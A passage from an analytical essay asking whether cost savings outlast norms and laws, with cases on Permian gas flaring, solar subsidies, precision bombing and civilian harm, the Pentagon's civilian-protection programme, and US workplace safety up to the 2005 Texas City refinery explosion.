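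Companies responded roughly as the table suggests. Ma reports that flaring events were at a five-year high in March 2026. Producers were burning gas "as quickly as they’re allowed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Negative West Texas Gas Prices Reveal Global Energy Mismatch* (2026). Few drillers cut production, because the war had pushed oil to nearly $100 a barrel and the profit on oil more than covered the loss on gas. Those that did held back 200 to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, around 1 percent of the basin's output, according to Transport Topics' *Texas Gas Drillers Shut Out of Oil Price Rally Shut Off Wells*.

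Flaring turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, which is better for the climate than releasing it, but flares burn incompletely and sometimes go out. Texas formally prohibits flaring, but Inside Climate News' *When Natural Gas Prices Cool, Flares Burn in the Permian Basin* reports that the state regulator grants thousands of exceptions a year, and that a shortage of pipeline capacity is grounds for one. Companies can therefore get an exception when they most want to flare.

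Even an imperfect rule has some effect. A company that could burn its gas for free wouldn't pay $2 to have it taken away, so some of the companies that now pay to ship their gas must face a penalty $L$, or some other cost of flaring, larger than their loss. EnergyNow notes that negative prices were uncommon a decade ago, when the rules were looser and many drillers could burn the gas they didn't want.

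Pipelines can restore the saving. The United States reduced flaring by 7 percent in 2025, the largest absolute reduction of any country, and Patti attributes the cut to new pipeline capacity in the Permian. More pipelines were due to open there later in 2026.

Xu (2026), in *Maintaining momentum*, reports that methane emissions per barrel of oil equivalent in the Permian fell by 23 percent in 2025, and by nearly two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. Local gas prices were weak for much of that time, so prices alone don't explain the decline. Total emissions must have fallen too, because output would have had to almost triple to cancel the improvement, and it grew by far less. Rhodium Group credits state and federal regulation, along with a trend towards cleaner production, for a similar national decline over the past decade. New equipment may also keep emissions down when gas is cheap, since a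 company that has replaced a leaky pump won't put the old one back.

In the Permian, flaring follows the local gas price closely, and it takes no new investment once the flare is installed. But leaks that depend on equipment and rules have kept declining despite low prices, at least up to 2025. The Trump administration wants to repeal the federal methane rules, and repeal would show how much of the decline depended on them.

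### Solar panels and the banks' climate alliance

The price changes discussed so far make cost savings look unreliable. The best evidence to the contrary comes from comparing how solar power and the banks' climate alliance fared after US politics turned against them.

In July 2025, Congress cut short the tax credits for solar and wind power. In January 2026, the EIA still expected companies to add 69 gigawatts of solar capacity over 2026 and 2027, and by November it had raised its forecast to 72. That would bring total solar capacity to 223 gigawatts in 2027, up from 123 in 2024. Companies also installed a record amount of battery storage in 2025, which lets them sell solar power after dark.

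A solar farm is also less exposed to later price changes than a gas plant. Its owner pays for the panels at the start and gets the sunlight free, so even if gas became very cheap, switching off the panels would save almost nothing. Cheap gas can discourage investment in new solar farms, but it barely affects those already running.

The banks' alliance had no such protection. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, asked its members to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest US banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to power. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, then HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The alliance closed in October 2025. This looks like the collapse of a conditional norm, in which each departure makes the next one easier.

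But the comparison favours savings less than it first appears to. Developers could still claim the solar credit if they began construction by early July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027, so the forecasts for those two years probably include a rush to beat the deadline. Congress largely spared the credits for batteries. Rhodium Group now expects US emissions in 2035 to be 26 to 35 percent below their 2005 level, compared with the 38 to 56 percent it expected a year earlier. It attributes most of the change to the cuts to tax credits and the repeal of climate rules.

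Sales and consumption fell quickly where subsidies ended abruptly. Sales of battery electric cars dropped sharply in the last quarter of 2025, after buyers' federal tax credits expired. US consumption of diesel made from plants and waste fats fell by 34 percent in 2025, after imported fuel lost its tax credit and uncertainty about federal blending rules discouraged domestic producers. Lorries can generally switch back to ordinary diesel the next day, so $k$ is almost zero. By contrast, sales of ordinary hybrid cars, which save their owners fuel, grew by 25 percent.

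The banks' departure doesn't clearly show how strong norms are either. Republican state officials had accused members of colluding against fossil fuel companies and threatened legal action, which gave the banks a reason to leave that was unrelated to the climate. Many of the banks also said they would keep their own targets, and a bank can join or leave an alliance without changing its lending.

Still, solar did better under political hostility than the alliance did, and the subsidy was not its only advantage. This supports the view that savings outlast good intentions, but only when those intentions are a voluntary promise that members can abandon by sending a letter. The last projects that began in time to claim the old credit are due to be finished around 2030, which should make it clearer how much of solar's growth depends on the remaining subsidy.

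## When the aim changes: precision weapons and civilian deaths

A power company still wants cheap electricity when gas prices rise, but an air force's goals are less stable. A new war or a new government can change what it wants to hit, even if its bombs stay just as accurate.

### What accuracy saves

US forces lost one aircraft for every 79 flights at the Thanh Hoa Bridge before laser-guided bombs destroyed it, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010).

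Engineers describe a bomb's accuracy by its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. US bombing had an average CEP of 420 feet at the start of the Vietnam War. In combat tests in 1968, 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs achieved 20 feet. If misses scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance $R$ is

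$$P = 1 - 2^{-(R/\text{CEP})^2}$$

The average number of bombs it takes to get one close enough is $1/P$:

| Bomb must land within | Unguided bombs needed | Laser-guided bombs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 feet | 637 | 2 |
| 100 feet | 26 | 1 |

An Air Force study found that laser-guided bombs were 100 to 200 times as effective as ordinary bombs against very hard targets, and 20 to 40 times as effective against softer ones. The formula therefore seems to overstate the advantage for the hardest targets, but its estimate is on about the right scale.

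The early guidance kits cost about $3,000 each and bolted onto ordinary bombs. If an aircraft worth $2 million carries four bombs, dropping 26 unguided bombs takes seven flights, and at the Thanh Hoa loss rate those flights cost about $177,000 in lost aircraft on average. The guided attack takes two flights, because the first version needed a second aircraft to point the laser, and it costs about $54,000, including the kit. The air force saves more than $120,000 on one target, without counting the aircrew or anyone on the ground.

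Even so, the US Air Force took two decades to exploit this saving fully. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, blames the culture of fighter pilots, who prized their skill at dive-bombing, more than any fault in the technology (though lasers did need clear air). Porter and van der Linde would recognise the pattern. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force finally built its strike operations around guided weapons, and their share of US munitions rose quickly:

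| Campaign | Guided share of munitions |
| --- | --- |
| Vietnam | under 1% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 35% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

In Kosovo, guided weapons accounted for 74 percent of the targets destroyed, and each one destroyed, on average, about five times as many targets as an unguided weapon. Planners may have reserved guided weapons for the targets they were surest of hitting, which would inflate that ratio. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite and works through cloud, was first used in that war. Watts puts the price of a complete JDAM at under $33,000, compared with $1.98 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

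For an air force that wants to destroy things, the saving $d$ is therefore large, and nothing on the horizon threatens it.

### How a method shaped a norm

According to the conventional account, the norm against intentionally attacking civilians, known as discrimination, pushed the US air forces towards precision. In this account, the norm barely restrained bombing in the Second World War but grew stronger afterwards through treaties and public anger over Korea and Vietnam.

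Goddard and Larkin think this gets the order wrong. They coded the moral arguments in 79 articles and editorials from the New York Times and law journals and found that opinion between 1925 and 1935 was split almost evenly. One side wanted to restrict bombing because it killed civilians, an argument favoured by Army and Navy officers who wanted to keep the airmen under their control. The other side, whose best-known member was the airman Billy Mitchell, argued that bombing civilians was humane because it would end wars quickly.

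Then the airmen acquired the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the Navy had sponsored for attacking ships. Instructors at their tactical school built a doctrine around hitting power grids, railways and factories. The doctrine gave the airmen an independent mission that still supported the army, and they defended it in the same moral terms their critics used. Some were sincere, but others, such as Major Harold George, testified that they preferred military targets because hitting them got better results, not because bombing civilians might "violate some precept of humanity". By the late 1930s, the argument for bombing civilians had almost vanished from the American press.

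On this account, the norm won partly because it suited a method that airmen wanted for other reasons, and it may then have persisted after it stopped being convenient. Daylight precision raids over Germany brought very heavy losses. At Schweinfurt, 198 of 291 bombers were lost or damaged, and 593 airmen did not return. Goddard and Larkin argue that the Americans could have reduced their losses by joining the British in bombing whole cities at night, but refused because precision had become part of the service's identity. In January 1945, General Ira Eaker wrote privately that history should never convict them of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street".

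This is some evidence that a norm can survive when it becomes burdensome to follow. But the commanders also believed that daylight raids were winning the war, which gave them a military reason to continue whether or not they were right. The raids did wear down German fighters by drawing them into battle. Eaker may also have been thinking of the service's reputation after the war.

The norm had also changed. People now judged a raid by whether the crew had followed a precision procedure rather than by whether civilians died. American bombers had a CEP of about 1,200 feet in 1943, so by the formula above only about one bomb in 200 would land within 100 feet of its aim point. One air commander calculated in 1941 that hitting a set of canal locks nine times would take more than 1,000 bombs. Such a raid still counted as discriminate because the crews were aiming at the locks. In March 1945, US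 bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, and the official report on that month's fire raids still described the object as industrial and strategic targets.

So people can go on honouring a norm after it has stopped protecting anyone, if they have come to measure it by the method.

Goddard and Larkin's evidence covers the 1920s to the 1940s, so it can't explain why NATO crews steered bombs into empty fields in 1999. The conventional account may well be right about the later period. The weapon could have shaped the norm in 1935, with the influence reversed by the 1990s.

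### Which targets count

Accuracy reduces harm around the aim point, so its value to bystanders depends on who chooses the aim point and how. In *Legitimate Targets?* (2014), the political scientist Janina Dill contrasts two ways of choosing targets. Under a logic of sufficiency, an air force attacks only what directly affects the fighting between the two militaries, such as tanks and ammunition. Under a logic of efficiency, it may attack anything of military and political significance, since that could end the war sooner. A guided bomb works equally well under either logic, but Dill argues that the modern understanding of discrimination favours efficiency.

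To see how much this matters, take three possible targets and some invented figures for the civilians an attack would kill:

| Target | Unguided attack | Guided attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ammunition depot outside a town | 2 | 0 |
| Headquarters in a city | 20 | 5 |
| Fighter's family home | 15 | 10 |

Suppose the commander approves any attack expected to kill no more than 5 civilians. With unguided bombs, only the depot qualifies, and 2 civilians die. With guided bombs, the headquarters qualifies too, and 5 civilians die in total, although every attack has become safer. If the commander then raises the limit to 10 while using the same guided bombs, all three attacks go ahead and 15 civilians die.

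According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, laser-guided bombs let US crews strike closer to civilian areas than before as early as 1972. Crews bombed the port of Haiphong without endangering foreign ships, and North Vietnam's largest power plant without damaging the dam beside it. Without guided bombs, they might have left both targets alone.

### Gaza

In December 2023, CNN reported a US intelligence assessment that 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza since October were unguided. The other 55 to 60 percent were guided, a much larger share than in NATO's Kosovo campaign. A US official also told CNN that Israeli crews were dropping the unguided bombs in dives, which makes them more accurate. Both points weaken the popular explanation that unguided bombs account for the number of deaths.

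NATO used roughly 23,000 munitions in 1999, a similar number. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from that campaign, in 90 incidents (many more than the 20 stray munitions in the official figure). By mid-December 2023, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 18,000 deaths. The two counts aren't equivalent, because the ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians and its total includes people killed by artillery and ground troops. Gaza is also very crowded, its residents couldn't leave, and Hamas fought from tunnels beneath them. Still, the difference is far too large for the share of guided bombs to explain, and going by that share alone, we would expect fewer deaths in Gaza.

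Target selection probably explains more. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They said that early in the war the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter marked by software called Lavender, and had often attacked these men at home. The military denied using software to identify fighters and said analysts examined each target independently.

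If the officers were right, the army had in effect raised the limit in the table above. One of them also said that the army used unguided bombs on junior fighters because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. A guided bomb saves money when the alternative is dozens of flights against a bridge, but that saving disappears when a cheap bomb will probably destroy the house anyway, the target has little military value, and guided bombs are scarce.

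### Cheap drones

A small drone with a camera can be more precise than any bomb, because its operator can watch the target until impact. Drones are also cheap enough for more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups to own them. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, reports that drones are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of them.

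They give more than one reason. Forces carry out more strikes, faster and against a wider range of targets, and check each target less. Some armies treat civilian property as a military objective because it helps sustain the enemy's war effort, a far-reaching application of Dill's logic of efficiency. AI systems propose targets faster than people can verify them. In many cases, the attackers mean to hit civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators around the Ukrainian city of Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

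These causes call for different remedies. When operators make hasty mistakes, better cameras and better checking would save lives, and the checking might even pay for itself by wasting fewer drones. But when operators are trying to kill civilians, as Bales and Mutschler warned, a better camera helps them do it by making their strikes more accurate.

### Precision's defenders and critics

Militaries defend precision weapons by arguing that war without them is worse. An army that can't hit one building may flatten the street, as Russian artillery and aircraft did in Grozny in 1999 and 2000. Many officers also say that sparing civilians helps them win. Matthew Isler, a retired brigadier general who led air operations against Islamic State in Mosul, says that protecting civilians "accelerates campaign success", according to a lawmakers' letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026). On this view,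 a competent commander has a selfish reason to protect civilians as well as a moral one.

Amos Fox, a US Army officer, drew a different conclusion from Mosul and calls it the precision paradox. When a precise strike fails to kill the enemy fighters in a building, they move to the next building, and the aircraft follow them. Fox describes the result as "a swath of death and destruction" (quoted in Goddard and Larkin). Under the break-even formula for rebound, if each strike does 80 percent less harm than an unguided attack would, five strikes cancel the gain.

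Fox shows how precise strikes can add up to a ruined city, but establishing the paradox requires a comparison with what would have happened without precision weapons. Islamic State had fortified Mosul and was holding civilians there. An army without guided bombs might have stayed out, or it might have used much more artillery. The paradox holds only if commanders fought inside the city in a way they would have rejected without precision weapons.

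In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argues more broadly that as the United States made its wars less brutal, Americans found them easier to tolerate, and so the wars went on without end. Leo Tolstoy raised the same worry in the nineteenth century, when humanitarians first tried to civilise war. Moyn wants people to ask whether a war should be happening at all, which they may stop asking once they are satisfied with how their side is fighting it. He doesn't want wars to be more brutal.

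Moyn's mechanism is plausible for drone strikes, which put few American lives at risk and made little news. But guided weapons and drones reduced both civilian and American deaths, so the effects of the two reductions are hard to separate. Brutal wars can also last a long time, as Vietnam did. And the US went to war with Iran in 2026 after dismantling much of the system meant to make its wars humane, which fits poorly with Moyn's argument.

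### The bombs stayed and the programme went

The Pentagon's programme for civilian harm mitigation and response began in August 2022 with a plan of 133 actions. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence followed in 2023 to train staff and spread lessons from past mistakes, and Congress required the Pentagon to operate it. A separate law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to comply with it.

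The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other 4. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it drastically. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, and by then the programme had largely stopped. The Army had ended funding for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. One regional command had given up most of its staff and duties for the programme by March 2025. An official at another command didn't want to spend resources on something that might soon change.

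People abandoned the programme because they expected others to do the same, much as the banks did with their climate alliance, so nobody needed to give a formal order.

The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one. Both laws remained in force. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the one that requires the centre, and the inspector general warned that the department might be failing to comply with the other. Such laws carry no automatic penalty, so $L$ stays small unless Congress or a court acts.

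US forces kept their guided weapons and used them heavily. Lawmakers cited a New York Times analysis suggesting that precision strikes had hit an Iranian drinking-water facility, which may have left 20,000 people without water in the summer heat. If so, the weapons' accuracy did not protect the people who depended on that facility.

The Iran war strained supplies. In August 2026, Defense One ran an article headlined "There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles" and another in which experts warned that the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China. Interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, so running short of them doesn't make bombing less accurate. A shortage of cruise missiles might, but commanders would probably turn to cheaper guided bombs before unguided ones, provided their aircraft could get close enough to drop them. At Watts's prices, a Tomahawk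 cost as much as 60 JDAMs. A shortage of guidance kits would be more dangerous for civilians.

### Was the programme a saving too?

Commanders valued the civilian-protection programme for practical as well as moral reasons, which complicates the conclusion that money-saving hardware survived while a programme based on norms and law did not. Before the cuts, the Pentagon asked them to choose between losing 65 percent of the programme's staff, keeping only a small central office, and closing it completely. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that all of them opposed the cuts. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (WJCT News, 2026) reports that the commanders said the programme helped them do their jobs and also cited a moral interest in protecting civilians. Military officials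 told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and that losing the programme would put missions at risk.

If they were right, the programme had a positive $d$ and Hegseth cut it anyway. One explanation is that the commanders got the benefit, but the decision belonged to a secretary whose priority was "lethality". This resembles the methane leaks where one company pays for the repair and another owns the gas. A second explanation is that the saving was hard to see. Anyone can see that a bridge is still standing after a bomb misses it, but nobody can point to the mistaken strike that a good analyst prevented. The commanders may also have overestimated the benefit, since the centre was still building up to full capacity when the cuts began.

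One part of the centre's work prospered, a prototype AI assistant that analyses information about civilians near a target. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 percent, and several more Army units asked for it. Overworked staff have an obvious reason to want such a tool, whatever they think of the programme's purpose. But the figure measures only speed, and civilians may not benefit if the assessments are worse or if planners use the time saved to approve more strikes.

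### What the death toll can't settle

In February 2026, a US attack hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In spring 2025, 52 days of US strikes on Yemen reportedly killed at least 224 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars, about as many as in the previous 23 years of US action there. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of people harmed.

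They may be right, but we can't tell from these figures. The United States was fighting on a much larger scale, so civilian deaths would probably have risen even with the old staff in place. The administration also widened the categories of people and things that forces could attack, and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force. All of this happened around the same time as the cuts. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets before and after the programme shrank.

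The Minab attack doesn't settle the question either. A fully staffed centre might have identified the school in advance, or commanders might have ignored its advice. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed and funded centre. The programme had also never been complete. The DoD Inspector General found slow hiring and weak oversight well before 2025, and the programme's steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. A former official at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played down the later damage.

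The cuts also made the question harder to answer, because the abandoned database would have held the necessary records. In May 2026, the head of Central Command said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, excluding the people killed in its strikes on boats. That is fewer than Airwars counted in Yemen alone. When a government stops counting civilian deaths, a norm against them becomes harder to enforce, because critics first have to argue about the numbers.

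### Attempts to restore the programme

Congress gave the Pentagon $11.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year and told it to spend the money on civilian protection. In a hearing after the inspector general's report, Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders that they were breaking the law by defunding the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July, ten lawmakers demanded to know how many staff remained and where the money had gone. The Pentagon's policy chief had already declined to draw up a plan for complying with the law, saying a review was under way.

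By late August 2026, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, which Rose and Allam attribute to the backlash over civilian deaths. If it happens, it will be because the deaths became politically damaging, and that pressure may fade as news coverage does. In September, a group of Western countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

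Rebuilding would also be slow. More than a dozen parts of the Pentagon had struggled to find qualified people the first time, and the plan to create a career path for them was unfinished when the work stopped. The programme took more than two years to build and collapsed within a few months. Switching costs now discourage a return to the option that is safer for civilians.

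## When the harm is rare: accidents in mines, factories and refineries

The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme was easy to cut partly because nobody could point to the mistaken strikes it had prevented. Factory and refinery managers face the same difficulty with explosions, which are too rare to show whether prevention is working. But cuts, falls and broken bones are common in their plants, and US statisticians have counted them for about a century. Self-interest has been much better at preventing these everyday injuries than at preventing disasters.

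Workers count as outsiders here because they suffer most of the harm but the employer chooses the method. Some of the harm still costs the employer money, since people may demand higher wages for a dangerous job.

### How injuries became expensive

American industry was unusually dangerous in 1900, largely because accidents cost employers little. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, families received compensation for only about half of the workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Courts usually sided with the employer if the worker had known the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake.

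British coal miners were safer than American ones in the early 1900s partly because coal was more expensive in Britain. Mine owners in both countries used whatever method recovered coal most cheaply. In Britain, where the coal was deep, they held up the roof with waste rock so that they could take out nearly all the coal, and they kept the miners close together. In the United States, coal was so plentiful that owners left pillars of it standing, and miners worked in separate rooms with a lot of blasting. Between 1900 and 1904, about 3.5 of every 1,000 American soft-coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.3 in Britain.

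Safety and profit were better aligned on American railways. Brakemen used to walk between moving freight cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. Automatic couplers and air brakes made both tasks unnecessary and also moved freight faster, so railways began to install them after 1888. Congress made them compulsory in 1893. Deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per 1,000 trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. Aldrich thinks later railway safety rules achieved little by comparison, because they addressed minor risks.

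Few other precautions paid for themselves until governments made accidents more expensive. A 1908 federal law raised what a worker's death cost an interstate railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws, employers paid a fixed amount for every injury, whoever was at fault. Many businesses liked the system because it made costs predictable. In the decision rule, compensation is part of $L$, the penalties an employer avoids by being careful.

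Large companies suddenly took an interest in safety, under the slogan "Safety First". They put guards on machines, required hard hats and safety glasses, and hired safety engineers. In 1913, they founded the National Safety Council to share information. In steelmaking, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 11.7 in 1937–1939, and deaths fell by about two-thirds. Compensation was only part of the reason. Electric power also replaced dangerous belts and shafts, and companies had fewer inexperienced workers because fewer people changed jobs.

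The economic historian Price Fishback found that under the new liability, factory accidents tended to fall but deaths in coal mines rose. A factory manager could fence off a machine and watch the floor, but coal miners worked out of sight, usually for pay by the ton, and decided for themselves when to stop digging and prop up the roof. Compensation gave them slightly less reason to stop. For many mine owners, paying claims was cheaper than supervising scattered workers.

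The workers' compensation system as a whole still seems to save lives, although its main purpose is to support injured people. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that workplace death rates in the United States would be up to a third higher without it.

### Booms

The compensation laws stayed in force, but injuries didn't keep falling. Aldrich gives these figures for injuries per million hours worked:

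| | 1926 | 1931 | 1939 | 1945 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | 24.2 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 18.6 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Coal mining | not given | 89.9 | 69.5 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 42.6 |

The factory injury rate rose by a quarter during the Second World War and by slightly more in the 1960s, when the economy was again growing quickly. Coal mining became safer during the war but barely improved in the 1960s. In 1968, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national safety law, but Congress did not pass one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981). Rising injuries added to the political pressure, and two years later Congress passed a similar law, which created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

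Booms bring in inexperienced workers, which could explain the rises without any change in employers' attitudes. But booms also weaken employers' incentive to provide safety training, because an hour of training takes an hour away from production, and the lost output is worth more when prices are high.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, set out this reasoning in a model. A mine sells its output at price $p$, and each accident costs it $\kappa$ in compensation, higher wages and bad publicity. Leaving out ordinary running costs, it expands until

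$$p = \kappa \times (\text{extra accidents from the last unit of output})$$

The extra accidents include those that happen because workers were digging instead of training. If the price of the metal doubles and $\kappa$ stays the same, the mine will dig ore that is twice as dangerous per tonne. But the higher price also gives the mine more cash to spend on safer equipment, so the model doesn't show whether total injuries will rise or fall.

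The researchers collected world prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 and compared each US mine's injuries with its injuries a year earlier. The United States produces too little of most of these metals to affect the world price. So if injuries at gold mines rise after the gold price does, the mines are unlikely to have caused both.

When the metal price rose by 1 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent in the next quarter. At this rate, a doubling of the price would raise the injury rate by about 11 percent. New recruits accounted for some of the extra injuries, but workers who had been at the mine for more than six months also got hurt more often. Violations found in routine safety inspections rose by 0.13 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price.

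So workers lose some safety in a boom but keep most of it. We'd expect this, because a mine can reduce safety by degrees. When prices rise, it postpones some training and maintenance but keeps its safety programme.

### Companies short of cash

The same study isolates the effect of cash by looking at companies whose mines produce different metals. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but an hour of work in the gold mine is worth no more than before. A 1 percent rise in the average price of the metals from a company's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by about 0.02 percent. This effect is small, but it is the opposite of what happens when the price of the mine's own metal rises.

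Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found a similar pattern across US industry. They looked at three events between 2002 and 2009 that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts were about to fall due had trouble borrowing again.
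- Oil price rises gave oil companies more money to spend on their businesses outside oil.

In each case, compared with similar workplaces, injuries fell where owners had gained cash or rose where they had lost it. The estimates imply that a large increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) reduces the injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 19 companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. Still, it is somewhat unlikely that all three results are wrong in the same direction.

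Cutting safety to save cash doesn't seem profitable in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with heavy caveats, that an extra injury costs a company about $99,000, partly through higher wages and lost production. But precautions save money slowly, so a company that needs cash this year may skip one that would have paid for itself in three years.

### What happened after buyouts

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, hoping to sell them at a profit some years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found fewer injuries after buyouts, even though debt seems to make workplaces less safe and these firms have a reputation for cutting costs. They matched government injury records to 244 companies that private equity firms had taken off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Annual injuries per employee fell by 11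 to 15 percent of their earlier level, relative to similar workplaces in the same industries.

The improvement began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government inspectors on unannounced visits were also less likely to find violations, so the companies weren't just hiding injuries. Cutting dangerous jobs doesn't explain the improvement well either, because job cuts were concentrated in workplaces that were already fairly safe. Injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt, which fits the earlier findings on cash.

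Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored everything more closely, sometimes including safety. Porter and van der Linde would see this as evidence that managers had been overlooking savings. Alternatively, injuries may have fallen because the stock market was no longer rewarding managers for short-term profits. They fell most in companies that had been followed by many analysts and whose shareholders had traded often. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mines became less safe when listed companies became their owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most.

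Buyers choose their targets, so they may have picked companies whose problems were easy to fix. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that owners can make workplaces safer while pursuing profit. But the leading causes of injury in these records are overexertion, falls and contact with objects, which happen often enough for an owner to notice an improvement within a year or two.

### Why a good injury record says little about explosions

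Suppose a refinery can buy two safety programmes for $1 million a year each. One halves everyday injuries and the other halves the chance of an explosion.

| | Everyday injuries | Explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often, without the programme | 50 a year | once in 500 years |
| Cost to the company each time | $100,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Average cost per year | $5 million | $3 million |
| Average saving from the programme | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |

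Both programmes are worth buying. But if a manager who will run the refinery for five years cancels the injury programme, there will be about 125 extra injuries, and everyone will know. If she cancels the explosion programme instead, she saves $5 million, and the chance of an explosion before she leaves rises from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. She will most likely be promoted for cutting costs. Her successor will see an even longer record without explosions and may conclude that the programme was never needed.

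The company can't correct this mistake from the refinery's own history, because it would take centuries to tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 1,000. This example also assumes that the company pays the full cost of the explosion. The incentive would be even weaker if much of the harm fell on neighbours who couldn't recover their losses, or if the damage exceeded what the company owns.

Engineers call the prevention of these rare, large disasters *process safety*, to distinguish it from the prevention of everyday injuries. It depends on things like working gauges, sound pipes and people who know what to do when a unit isn't running normally, rather than on protective gear like hard hats.

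### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet. Shortly after 1 p.m., it showed 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

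The liquid overflowed into a pipe, and the pressure forced open three relief valves. These emptied into a drum with a chimney open to the air, a design from the 1950s. Liquid shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

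The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the disaster to decisions made over many years. Amoco, the previous owner, had rebuilt the drum in 1997 without connecting it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. BP's engineers proposed adding a flare in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option.

Capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. After BP took over in 1999, its executives told refineries to cut running costs by 25 percent. The head of another refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In late 2004, executives asked for another 25 percent cut, and the refinery's head negotiated back less than half of it. The refinery made over $1 billion in profit that year, more than any other BP refinery.

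Meanwhile, in July 2004, the refinery's managers showed a visiting executive an injury rate they called the "best ever". Four months earlier, a furnace pipe had ruptured and caused a $30 million fire. Three workers died in two accidents that year, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

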